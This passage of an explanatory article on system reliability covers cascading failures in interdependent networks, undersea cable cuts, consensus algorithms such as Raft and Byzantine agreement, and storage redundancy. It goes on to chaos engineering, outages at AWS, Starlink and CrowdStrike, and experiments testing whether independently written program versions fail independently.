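2. The losses split A into parts, and every node outside the largest part stops. Their partners in B stop too.
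3. These new losses split B, whose links run differently, and more nodes stop in both networks.
4. The process goes back and forth until no more nodes lose contact, or until nothing is left.

If both are random networks with an average of four links per node, the pair collapses when the surviving share of nodes falls below $2.4554/4$, or about 61%. Losing 39% of nodes is therefore enough to destroy both, whereas one network alone collapses after losing 75%. The table follows from the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues for very large networks and uses Baran's measure of survival.

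| Nodes removed at random | Share still working, one network alone | Share still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

As more nodes are removed, the working share of a single network falls gradually to zero, but that of the dependent pair drops from about 31% to zero at the critical point. This collapse can take many rounds. With 40% of the nodes removed, the working share falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34% in the first five rounds. The damage continues until no large connected part remains, even though the shrinking losses make it look about to stop.

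Hubs also lose their advantage when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, at the same average number of links, networks with more unequal link counts were easier to destroy. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node is cut off. Poorly connected nodes are common in such networks because, with the average fixed, a few nodes with very many links leave few for most of the others.

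The model is deliberately harsh because it gives every node exactly one partner and no backup, whereas many real exchanges have batteries and generators. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, therefore also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. The exact figure of 39% does not apply to any real power grid, but the model shows that calculating the safety of two networks separately can greatly overestimate how safe both are.

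### Cuts to undersea cables

Most international Internet traffic travels through cables on the seabed, and the effect of a break depends on what other routes are available. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reported severe disruption for subscribers across Syria after damage to a single cable between Tartous and Alexandria. The Philippines had more alternative routes when a cable to Singapore failed in October 2026. According to Daily Tribune's *Converge limits impact of Singapore cable outage* (2026), the provider Converge moved most of the affected traffic to another cable system, though some customers had trouble reaching services hosted in Singapore. Daily Tribune's *Globe taps backup links after cable break* (2026) reported that Globe, a competitor, also rerouted its traffic but that its customers had slower connections.

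Cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025 affected many more countries, damaging at least four cable systems that link Europe with the Middle East and India: SMW4, IMEWE, FALCON and the Europe India Gateway. Capacity reported that specialists suspected a ship had dragged its anchor through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the sea. TRT World's *Red Sea cable cuts paralyse internet access in Asia, Middle East* reported that NetBlocks, which monitors Internet access, placed the failures of SMW4 and IMEWE near Jeddah, about 1,000 kilometres further north. If one anchor cut all four, this was a common-cause failure. The cables had different owners but ran through the same narrow sea, so they were not four independent routes.

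After cables in the Red Sea were cut, Microsoft rerouted the traffic of its cloud service, Azure, without an interruption. It warned customers of longer delays, starting at 05:45 UTC on 6 September, on connections that had previously crossed the Middle East (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet*, 2025). A day later, the company considered the problem resolved (The Maritime Executive, *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays*, 2025). Kentik (2025), a firm that measures network performance, saw no effects that began at the time Microsoft gave. It found that other cloud services had also slowed down, and that Azure might have been one of the least affected.

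After the cuts, NetBlocks reported worse connections in India and Pakistan, and customers of the United Arab Emirates' two main providers complained of slow service. Particle.news' *Red Sea Cable Cuts Disrupt AsiaEurope Internet Routes*, a news aggregator's summary, reports added delays of about 20% between Delhi and London and 30% between Mumbai and Frankfurt, citing Cloudflare and other monitors. Some added delay is unavoidable on a longer route because each extra 1,000 kilometres of cable adds about five milliseconds in each direction. Congestion on the remaining cables can add more.

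Traffic was rerouted within about a day, but the cables took much longer to repair. Gulf News (2025) estimated that repairs would take two to six weeks, and described a three-week repair of another Red Sea cable that March as faster than average. Until a repair ship finishes, the network has fewer spare routes.

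## Computer services that keep copies on many machines

Online services keep several copies of their data, known as replicas, on different machines, so that losing one machine doesn't destroy the only record of data such as a customer's bank balance. The replicas have to match even as the data changes. If one machine records a withdrawal and another misses it, a customer may be able to spend the same money twice. The machines therefore need a way to agree on one record even when some of them crash.

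### A shared log on five servers

Many services use a replicated log, a numbered list of commands such as "take £50 from account 12". Every server stores the same list and carries out the commands in the same order, so they all arrive at the same balances. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, an algorithm that keeps the lists identical and was designed to be easier to understand than Paxos, the standard algorithm at the time.

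A typical Raft group has five servers. One is the leader, which receives every command and passes it on to the other four, the followers. Suppose that A leads servers B to E and that a customer withdraws £50:

1. A adds the withdrawal to its log as entry 8 and sends it to the others.
2. B and C store the entry and confirm. D and E have a slow connection and do not receive it yet.
3. Three of the five servers now hold the entry, so A treats it as committed, meaning permanent. A deducts the money and confirms the withdrawal to the customer.
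4. A crashes, and its regular signals to the followers stop.
5. Each follower waits for a random time, between 150 and 300 milliseconds. D's time runs out first, so D starts a new term (a numbered period with at most one leader) and asks the others for their votes.
6. B and C refuse because their logs are more up to date than D's. D gets only its own vote and E's.
7. B's time runs out next. It starts another term, wins the votes of C, D and E, and becomes leader.
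8. B sends entry 8 to D and E. When A restarts, it receives a message with the higher term number and becomes a follower.

If A had crashed before any other server stored entry 8, the new leader would have lacked the entry and later deleted it from A's log. The customer would not have received a confirmation, so the record would still be correct.

A new leader may find that three servers hold an entry that an earlier leader had not committed when it crashed. Those copies alone do not make the entry permanent, because a server whose last entry comes from a later term could still win an election and overwrite it. The new leader must therefore commit an entry of its own, which makes all earlier entries permanent too.

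### Why a majority is enough

Any two groups of three servers out of five share at least one member, because two separate groups would need six servers. At least one of the servers that elected B had therefore stored entry 8. A server votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own, so no candidate without the entry could have won. The overlap also prevents two leaders in one term, since each server can vote only once per term.

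Now suppose that no server crashes, but a broken link separates A and B from the other three. A cannot commit anything, because it can reach only one server besides itself. C, D and E can elect a new leader and carry on. This keeps a single record, but customers who can reach only A and B have to wait until the link works again.

The same reasoning gives the number of replicas that a service needs. The quorum is the minimum number that must respond before the group acts. If $f$ of $N$ replicas may crash, the group cannot wait for more than $N-f$ responses. Any two groups of that size must overlap, so together they must have more than $N$ members:

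$$2(N-f) > N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge 2f+1$$

Surviving one crash therefore takes three replicas, and surviving two takes five. A group of four still survives only one crash, because its quorum rises to three. Two replicas would be enough to survive one crash if the remaining one could safely work alone, but a server that loses contact with its only partner cannot determine whether the partner has crashed or is still serving customers on the far side of a broken link.

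If each server is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, a group of three lacks a majority about 0.03% of the time and a group of five about 0.001% of the time. These figures depend on someone replacing broken servers, but changing the group's membership can leave it with two leaders. When a group grows from three servers to five, two of the old servers could elect one leader as a majority under the old rules while the other three servers elect another under the new rules. To prevent this, Raft requires a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one for every decision during the change.

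### Telling a dead machine from a slow one

B became leader because A had gone silent, but a silent server has not necessarily crashed. It may be busy, or its messages may be late. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this uncertainty limits every algorithm.

Fischer and colleagues considered a group of running programs, called processes, that each start with 0 or 1 and must all settle on the same value. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but it can take any length of time. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash. They showed that if even one process might crash, no algorithm can guarantee that the group ever reaches a decision.

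The proof first shows that the inputs alone cannot always determine the outcome. The possible sets of inputs can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one process's value. If every set had a fixed outcome, then somewhere in this order a set that leads to 0 would be next to one that leads to 1. But if the process whose value differs crashes before it sends anything, the other processes cannot tell the two sets apart, so they must decide the same way in both. At least one set of inputs therefore leaves the outcome open.

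The rest of the proof shows that bad timing can keep the outcome open. Take any message waiting for delivery, and suppose no order of events could deliver it and leave the outcome open. Then at some moment the decision would depend on whether this message or another event came first. If the two events concern different processes, their order makes no difference. If they concern the same process, that process could stop just then, and the others would have to decide without being able to find out the order. Their decision would fit only one of the two orders, which is a contradiction. Some order of events must therefore deliver the message and leave the outcome open, so the group can receive message after message without deciding. No process crashes in this endless run, but the algorithm still fails because it has to allow for a crash that it could not detect.

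Such a run needs an extremely unlucky order of message deliveries, and Fischer and colleagues did not claim that agreement is impossible in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or algorithms that reach a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

Practical systems use timeouts to detect likely failures. In Raft, a follower starts an election if it receives no message from the leader before its timeout expires, even though the leader may be alive. If the leader was only slow, the election causes a short interruption, and the old leader steps down when it receives a message with a higher term number. Timing affects only how soon the service responds, and the log stays correct because committing an entry always takes a majority of the machines.

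The waiting times are random because followers that start an election together tend to vote for themselves, leaving no winner. Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group under conditions chosen to encourage split votes. With identical waiting times of 150 milliseconds, the group consistently took more than 10 seconds to replace the leader. Spreading the times over 5 milliseconds cut the median replacement time to 287 milliseconds. With a spread of 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

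Shorter waits for a leader's signal speed up recovery but cause more false alarms. With waits of 12 to 24 milliseconds, the group elected a new leader in 35 milliseconds on average, but with shorter waits, followers started elections before a working leader's signals could reach them. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend waits of 150 to 300 milliseconds. This range works because messages between servers usually take less than 20 milliseconds and servers typically run for months between crashes.

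### Members that send false messages

Raft is designed for servers that fail by stopping. A faulty server might instead confirm entry 8, a withdrawal, then lose it and vote for a candidate that lacks it. If that server is the only one in both the majority that confirmed the entry and the majority that elected the new leader, the leader can overwrite the withdrawal even though it was committed.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied faults like this using a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he gave.

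Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says he was ordered to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He must attack if the commander is loyal, and since he cannot tell the cases apart, he must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

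The result extends to larger armies, where coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals. If some method let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of $f$ generals. A single traitor among the three would control only $f$ parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

With four generals and one traitor, one extra round of messages is enough. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received and follows the majority of the three orders he then knows. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true orders and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three orders and reach the same result. In a note on Microsoft's page for the paper, Lamport credits Shostak with the original method for four generals and Pease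 with extending it to larger groups.

The method assumes that every message arrives intact and that the receiver can identify the sender and detect a missing message. Detecting a missing message requires a known limit on delays and closely synchronised clocks, which the processes in the 1985 proof do not have. The method can also require many messages. Its last round takes up to 6 with four generals and one traitor, 120 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten generals and three traitors, although generals can combine some messages.

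Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. If a traitorous commander signs an order to attack and another to retreat, his two lieutenants can show each other the signed orders. This proves his treachery, and both then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures a group of any size can cope with any number of traitors. Signatures ensure that the loyal members agree, but not that their information is correct. A service that takes the majority of its replicas' results still needs $2f+1$ replicas to outvote $f$ wrong ones.

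A replicated log that cannot rely on messages arriving in time needs $3f+1$ replicas even with signatures. It can wait for only $N-f$ responses, because $f$ replicas may stay silent. Any two groups of that size share at least $N-2f$ members, and up to $f$ of those may be faulty and confirm different entries to each group. For the groups to share at least one honest member, $N-2f$ must be at least $f+1$, which gives

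$$N \ge 3f+1$$

A faulty radar can act like a traitorous commander by sending different readings to different computers. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting all the computers to the same wire does not solve this because some may read a weak signal as a 0 and others as a 1. Designers of less critical systems usually assume that a computer may fail to respond but will never give a wrong answer, because full protection requires so many resources.

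### Storing data without full copies

A few servers are enough to agree on a log, but a large service also has to store enormous amounts of data. Keeping three full copies takes three times the space of the original, and the data survives the loss of any two. Erasure coding can protect data in less space by storing values calculated from the data.

Suppose two machines store the numbers 5 and 8, and a third stores their sum, 13. If the machine with the 5 fails, subtracting 8 from 13 recovers the number. A Reed–Solomon code extends this idea to more blocks. In a code with six data blocks and three parity blocks, each parity block combines the six data blocks in a different way. Any six of the nine blocks provide enough equations to calculate the other three, so the data survives the loss of any three blocks. The nine blocks take 1.5 times the space of the original data.

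A file coded across nine machines can survive the loss of any three, while a file copied in full to three machines can survive the loss of only two. The coded file is not always safer, however, because it depends on more machines that can fail. If each machine is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, the copied file is unreadable about one time in a million and the coded file about 1.2 times in a million. At 0.1%, the coded file is about eight times safer than the copied one, but at 10%, it is about eight times more likely to be unreadable. Coding therefore works best with machines that are fairly reliable or quickly repaired.

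Repair takes more work with a code, because replacing one of the nine blocks means reading six others, while a lost copy can be replaced by reading one surviving copy. Rebuilding a block also requires knowing which blocks are bad. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) reports that between one in a million and one in ten million of the older blocks in Google's file system no longer matched their checksums, short values that the system had calculated from the data when first writing it. When a block doesn't match its checksum, the system can treat it as missing and rebuild it.

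### How Google's machines failed

Ford and colleagues recorded a year of failures in tens of Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. The figures describe the hardware and software of around 2010. A machine counted as unavailable when it stopped answering regular checks. Fewer than 10% of these episodes lasted longer than 15 minutes, so Google's file system normally waited 15 minutes before rebuilding the missing data elsewhere. Raft waits less than a third of a second before starting an election because a needless election does little harm, while needlessly rebuilding a machine's data takes capacity away from users.

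A machine became unavailable once every 4.3 months on average, while disks lasted 10 to 50 years. Maintenance was a major cause of machine outages. Planned reboots, for example to upgrade the operating system, caused about six times as much downtime as unplanned ones. In a mathematical model of the clusters, cutting disk failures by 10% improved the availability of data with three copies by less than 1.5%, while cutting machine failures by 10% could improve it by 18%.

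Many of the machines failed together. The study grouped failures into bursts, with each failure coming within two minutes of the one before, and found that 37% of all failures belonged to a burst of at least two machines. About 8% of unrelated failures would fall into such a burst by chance, so the share with a common cause was probably somewhat lower than 37%. Larger bursts tended to concentrate in particular racks, the cabinets whose machines may share a network switch or a power cable. Power cuts and upgrades that restarted one machine after another also produced bursts.

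The researchers used their model to estimate how long a stripe (one piece of data together with its copies or parity blocks) would remain available. They compared the failures they observed with an equal number of independent ones.

| Storage method | Space, relative to the data | Average time until a stripe is unavailable, observed failures | The same, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
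| Two copies | 2 times | 400 years | 1,400 years |
| Three copies | 3 times | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years |
| Four copies | 4 times | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years |
| Six data and three parity blocks | 1.5 times | 28,000 years | 14 billion years |
| Eight data and four parity blocks | 1.5 times | 140,000 years | 49 trillion years |

These times are for a single stripe. In a cluster with a million stripes and three copies of each, a stripe would become unavailable about once a week on average. Assuming that failures are independent would give an average of once every 3.7 years, about 200 times as long. For stripes with eight data and four parity blocks, the assumption exaggerates the time by a factor of about 350 million. As in the first section's beta-factor calculation, the error is largest where redundancy is greatest. Extra copies still help, because a burst usually affects only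 part of a cluster, but much less than independence would predict. A fourth copy multiplies the average time by 20 instead of about 2,000.

The model was only roughly accurate. In the two clusters for which Ford and colleagues give both predicted and measured times, one prediction was about three times too long and the other about five times too short. Such errors matter little compared with factors of 200 or 350 million, but they make it uncertain whether six data and three parity blocks last longer than three copies. The code's smaller storage requirement is a clearer advantage.

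Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of faster repair. For stripes with six data and three parity blocks, cutting recovery time by 10% would reduce unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. With the observed bursts of failures, even a 90% cut in recovery time would reduce unavailability by only 6%.

Placing the copies further apart is more effective. At least for stripes with many blocks, putting each block in a different rack typically tripled the average time until small and medium-sized bursts of failures made the stripe unavailable. In the model, four copies split between two data centres lasted nearly 80 times as long as four copies in one, if recovery between the centres took a day. That estimate assumes the data centres fail independently. They may not if they depend on the same software or network service. In the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, a single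 shared fault spread widely.

### Disabling machines on purpose

Recovery software runs only when something fails, so a mistake in it can stay hidden for years. Netflix therefore switches off some of its own machines while customers are using them. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down virtual machines at random, but only during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix described the program publicly in 2011, according to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025).

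Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) named the wider practice in *Chaos Engineering* and described it as a form of experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay normal during a particular failure, and then cause that failure for some users and not others. Netflix's main measure is the number of videos customers start per second, which follows a regular daily pattern.

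*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Netflix service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If this service fails, viewers should still be able to watch, although videos will start from the beginning. To test this, Netflix's software randomly selects 1% of users and makes all their requests to the service fail, and selects another 1% as a control group. Each group gets its own small set of servers, so engineers can compare the users' success in starting videos and the load on the machines.

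The experiments can harm real customers, so the software stops an experiment early if too many users in it have trouble. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, also recommends starting with a small part of the system and having a way to undo the change.

Testing how a system handles slow services matters as much as testing how it handles dead ones. In one failure at Netflix, an overloaded server took longer and longer to answer. Another program kept adding unanswered requests to a queue with no size limit until the program ran out of memory and failed too. The slow server did more damage than a dead one might have, much as the robots with failed motors held back their swarm.

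Basiri and colleagues consider Chaos Monkey a success because all of Netflix's engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a machine. This is the company's own assessment of how its engineers work, and it doesn't measure how many outages the program has prevented. A controlled experiment can measure whether users notice a particular failure on a particular day, but measuring the effect on outages would require comparing similar services with and without chaos engineering over years.

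Passing a test may also give false confidence if the failure came at a harmless moment. For example, a payment service that fails before charging a card can safely try again, but if it fails just after, trying again may charge the customer twice. *SequenceFI* (2026) therefore proposes triggering faults only after specified events.

Chaos Monkey's random shutdowns mostly test the loss of single machines. To test larger losses, Netflix runs a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, which sends the traffic of an entire Amazon region to other regions. The region itself keeps running, because Netflix cannot switch it off, so the exercise may not reveal that a service elsewhere still depends on something there.

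## Outages that disabled every copy at once

Even a service that keeps its data on thousands of machines can depend on something that exists only once, such as an address or a central control program, or send the same faulty update to every machine. Spare machines are little help in either case. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to other companies, had such a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. It affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that it also took the messaging service Signal offline for hours.

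### How a database lost its address

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software that keeps DynamoDB's directory entries up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate groups of data centres and put the plans into effect. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

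1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. The faster Enactor then began its usual clean-up, deleting plans much older than its own.
4. At that moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
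5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and every address in the entry disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. AWS reports no failure of the database machines, but no program could open a new connection to them through the region's public address.

This fault could occur only with at least two working Enactors, because one had to overwrite another's work. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one fails. Running only one would prevent the race but create a single point of failure, so a better remedy is to check a plan's age again just before writing it.

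### Why recovery took another twelve hours

Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours. The last of the main disruptions ended nearly twelve hours after that.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit requests to the servers that manage AWS's rented computers, and start restarting those servers |
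| 5:28 a.m. | The managing servers are back in control of all their machines, but network updates have piled up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of equipment that fails health checks |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network updates reach new computers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new computers normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main disruptions ends |

Most of the delay started in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its managing servers hold a lease on each physical machine and confirm it every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. Without DynamoDB, the checks failed and leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running kept running, but a physical machine without a lease could not accept a new virtual computer.

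When DynamoDB came back, the managing servers tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited new work and restarted servers to empty the queues.

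The next backlog was in network settings for new computers. Some computers started without a working connection, and health checks marked them faulty, then healthy, then faulty again. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic switch that took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning the switch off.

Another safeguard failed because its designers had planned for crash failures but not Byzantine ones. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as intended. It could also bypass a program that supplies account details if requests to that program failed. But the program returned invalid replies, which did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

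### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the problem is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave a common description to failures that engineers had known under many names, such as retry storms and death spirals. The failure of EC2's managing servers fits this description well, since restoring DynamoDB removed the original problem but did not end the overload.

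For example, suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and users send 80. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to twice. The server handles requests in order of arrival, including those whose senders have stopped waiting.

1. The server freezes for five seconds.
2. Requests keep coming. In the first second 80 arrive, in the next 160 (80 new ones and 80 repeats), and then 240 in each of the remaining three. When the server resumes, 960 requests are waiting.
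3. A new request now has to wait 9.6 seconds, but its sender gives up after one. The server spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for.
4. Because no answer arrives in time, users' programs still send every request three times. The server receives 240 requests a second and handles 100, so the queue grows by 140 a second.

A minute later, 9,360 requests are waiting, although the server has worked at full speed since the freeze ended. Without retries, only 400 requests would have been waiting when the freeze ended, and the spare capacity of 20 requests a second would have cleared them in 20 seconds. A freeze of half a second would have done no lasting harm even with retries, because the server would have answered the 40 waiting requests before their senders gave up.

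Retries can at most triple the load here, so the server is sure to recover from any temporary problem only if users normally send fewer than

$$\frac{\text{capacity}}{\text{largest possible multiplication of the load}} = \frac{100}{3} \approx 33$$

requests a second. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general version of this rule, which also covers reactions that reduce a system's capacity. They give the example of a database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered from a severe overload by itself.

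Running at a third of capacity is expensive, so most operators accept some risk. For example, a system whose database can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle and answers too slowly for the cache to refill. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that it is sometimes impossible to avoid this vulnerable state altogether.

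Huang and colleagues tested how retries affect a three-replica database that used the Raft method from the previous section. They restricted the leader's processing power for a few seconds and watched whether the database recovered.

| Cut in the leader's processing power | Duration | Normal load, requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
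| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. No replica had crashed, and the leader had regained its full processing power. The exact boundary applies only to this setup, but the experiment shows that one extra second can turn a brief slowdown into a lasting outage.

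The team searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to Huang (2022), to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 and added one from inside Twitter. That is a small share of the reports, but it includes at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and the longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify them, and companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents. The figures support the claim that metastable failures cause some of the worst outages, but they do not give a failure rate.

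Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. These problems remain difficult to predict in a particular service. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulations and small working imitations of a service to find the conditions that make it vulnerable.

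### Starlink and CrowdStrike

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite Internet service, went down around the world for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. Thousands of its satellites were still in orbit and working. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's head of engineering, said the cause was a failure of internal software services that run the core network. SpaceX gave few details, so it is unclear why those services failed.

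When one satellite fails, another soon passes overhead, so the network is well protected against the loss of satellites. But satellites cannot take over the work of the central software, so adding more would not have shortened the outage, which lasted two and a half hours, or about 0.03% of a year.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers by sending out a faulty data file. The file gave new instructions for detecting attacks to CrowdStrike's Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. It made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20, and Falcon crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

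CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already loaded it. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a corrected file. Staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million computers would have taken more than two million hours of work.

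These computers shared no central controller, and most belonged to unrelated organisations. A hospital's spare computers failed along with its main ones because both ran the same program and received the same file. For a fault like this, almost all failures have a common cause, so $\beta$ in the beta-factor model is close to one.

### Does diversity help?

Macs and Linux machines kept working during the CrowdStrike outage because the faulty file was only for Windows. Engineers have long hoped to get the same protection within a single system. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system takes the answer that most versions give. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

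Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

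The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. The actual count was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

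Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Contact between classmates probably does not explain this, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

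Voting still reduced failures. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that a group of three versions failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single version.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, an early advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed no rigorous method, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair. They argued that strict rules for specifying, testing and communicating would have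 removed most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had counted similar faults but had not tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not establish independence. They also cited a NASA experiment that rejected independence too, using 20 versions written by a method close to the one their critics recommended. Their argument is the stronger one on this narrow question. They claimed only that nobody should assume independence when calculating how safe a system is, not that diversity was useless.

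Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a more cautious defence of the method. He points out that the launch problem may be close to a worst case because it combines many conditions with "or", which hides errors. Suppose two programs each get one condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, but the error affects the result only on the 10% of inputs where no other condition holds. Each program gives a wrong result on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, they would coincide on one input in a million. But both programs' errors affect the result only on the same 10% of inputs, so the failures coincide on $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$ of inputs, or ten in a million.

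Later experiments with better specifications and more testing produced fewer shared faults. In a flight-control study that Bishop reviews, groups of three versions were about 13 times as reliable as single versions after the first round of acceptance tests, compared with four times in the NASA experiment. After the second round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. The better methods improved the individual programs more clearly than they improved the benefit of voting. Bishop concludes that diversity inspires the most confidence when faults are already rare, and that it cannot replace careful quality control.

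The benefit is also hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues examined a claim that three ordinary versions are a better investment than one excellent version. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the operating conditions, and tended to help less when the versions were more reliable. The Knight and Leveson data showed the opposite trend. Writing $N$ versions also costs roughly $N$ times as much as one. AI coding agents make extra versions much cheaper, but Shape of Code reports that a 2026 repeat of the experiment with such agents again found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

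Different versions also cannot correct a mistake in the specification they all follow. Three separately written Enactors could have run into the same race if each had checked a plan's age only once, as the specification required. Diversity protects against more kinds of mistake when the systems do different things. Some Canadian-designed nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so neither depends on the other or on a vote.

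### Limiting how far a fault spreads

A staged rollout sends a change to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers and waited, it would probably have seen the crashes within minutes and spared most of the rest. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself, but CrowdStrike sent data files to everyone at once. It has since begun staging these files too.

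Releasing a change in stages delays it. With stages of 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and a four-hour wait after each of the first three, the last half of the machines get the change twelve hours late. If the change is a security update, attackers have another twelve hours to exploit those machines. Staged releases also miss rare faults. If a fault strikes one machine in 10,000 each day, a four-hour trial on 1,000 machines has less than a 2% chance of revealing it. The race between the Enactors was this kind of fault, and it went unnoticed in working software until an unlucky sequence of delays triggered it.

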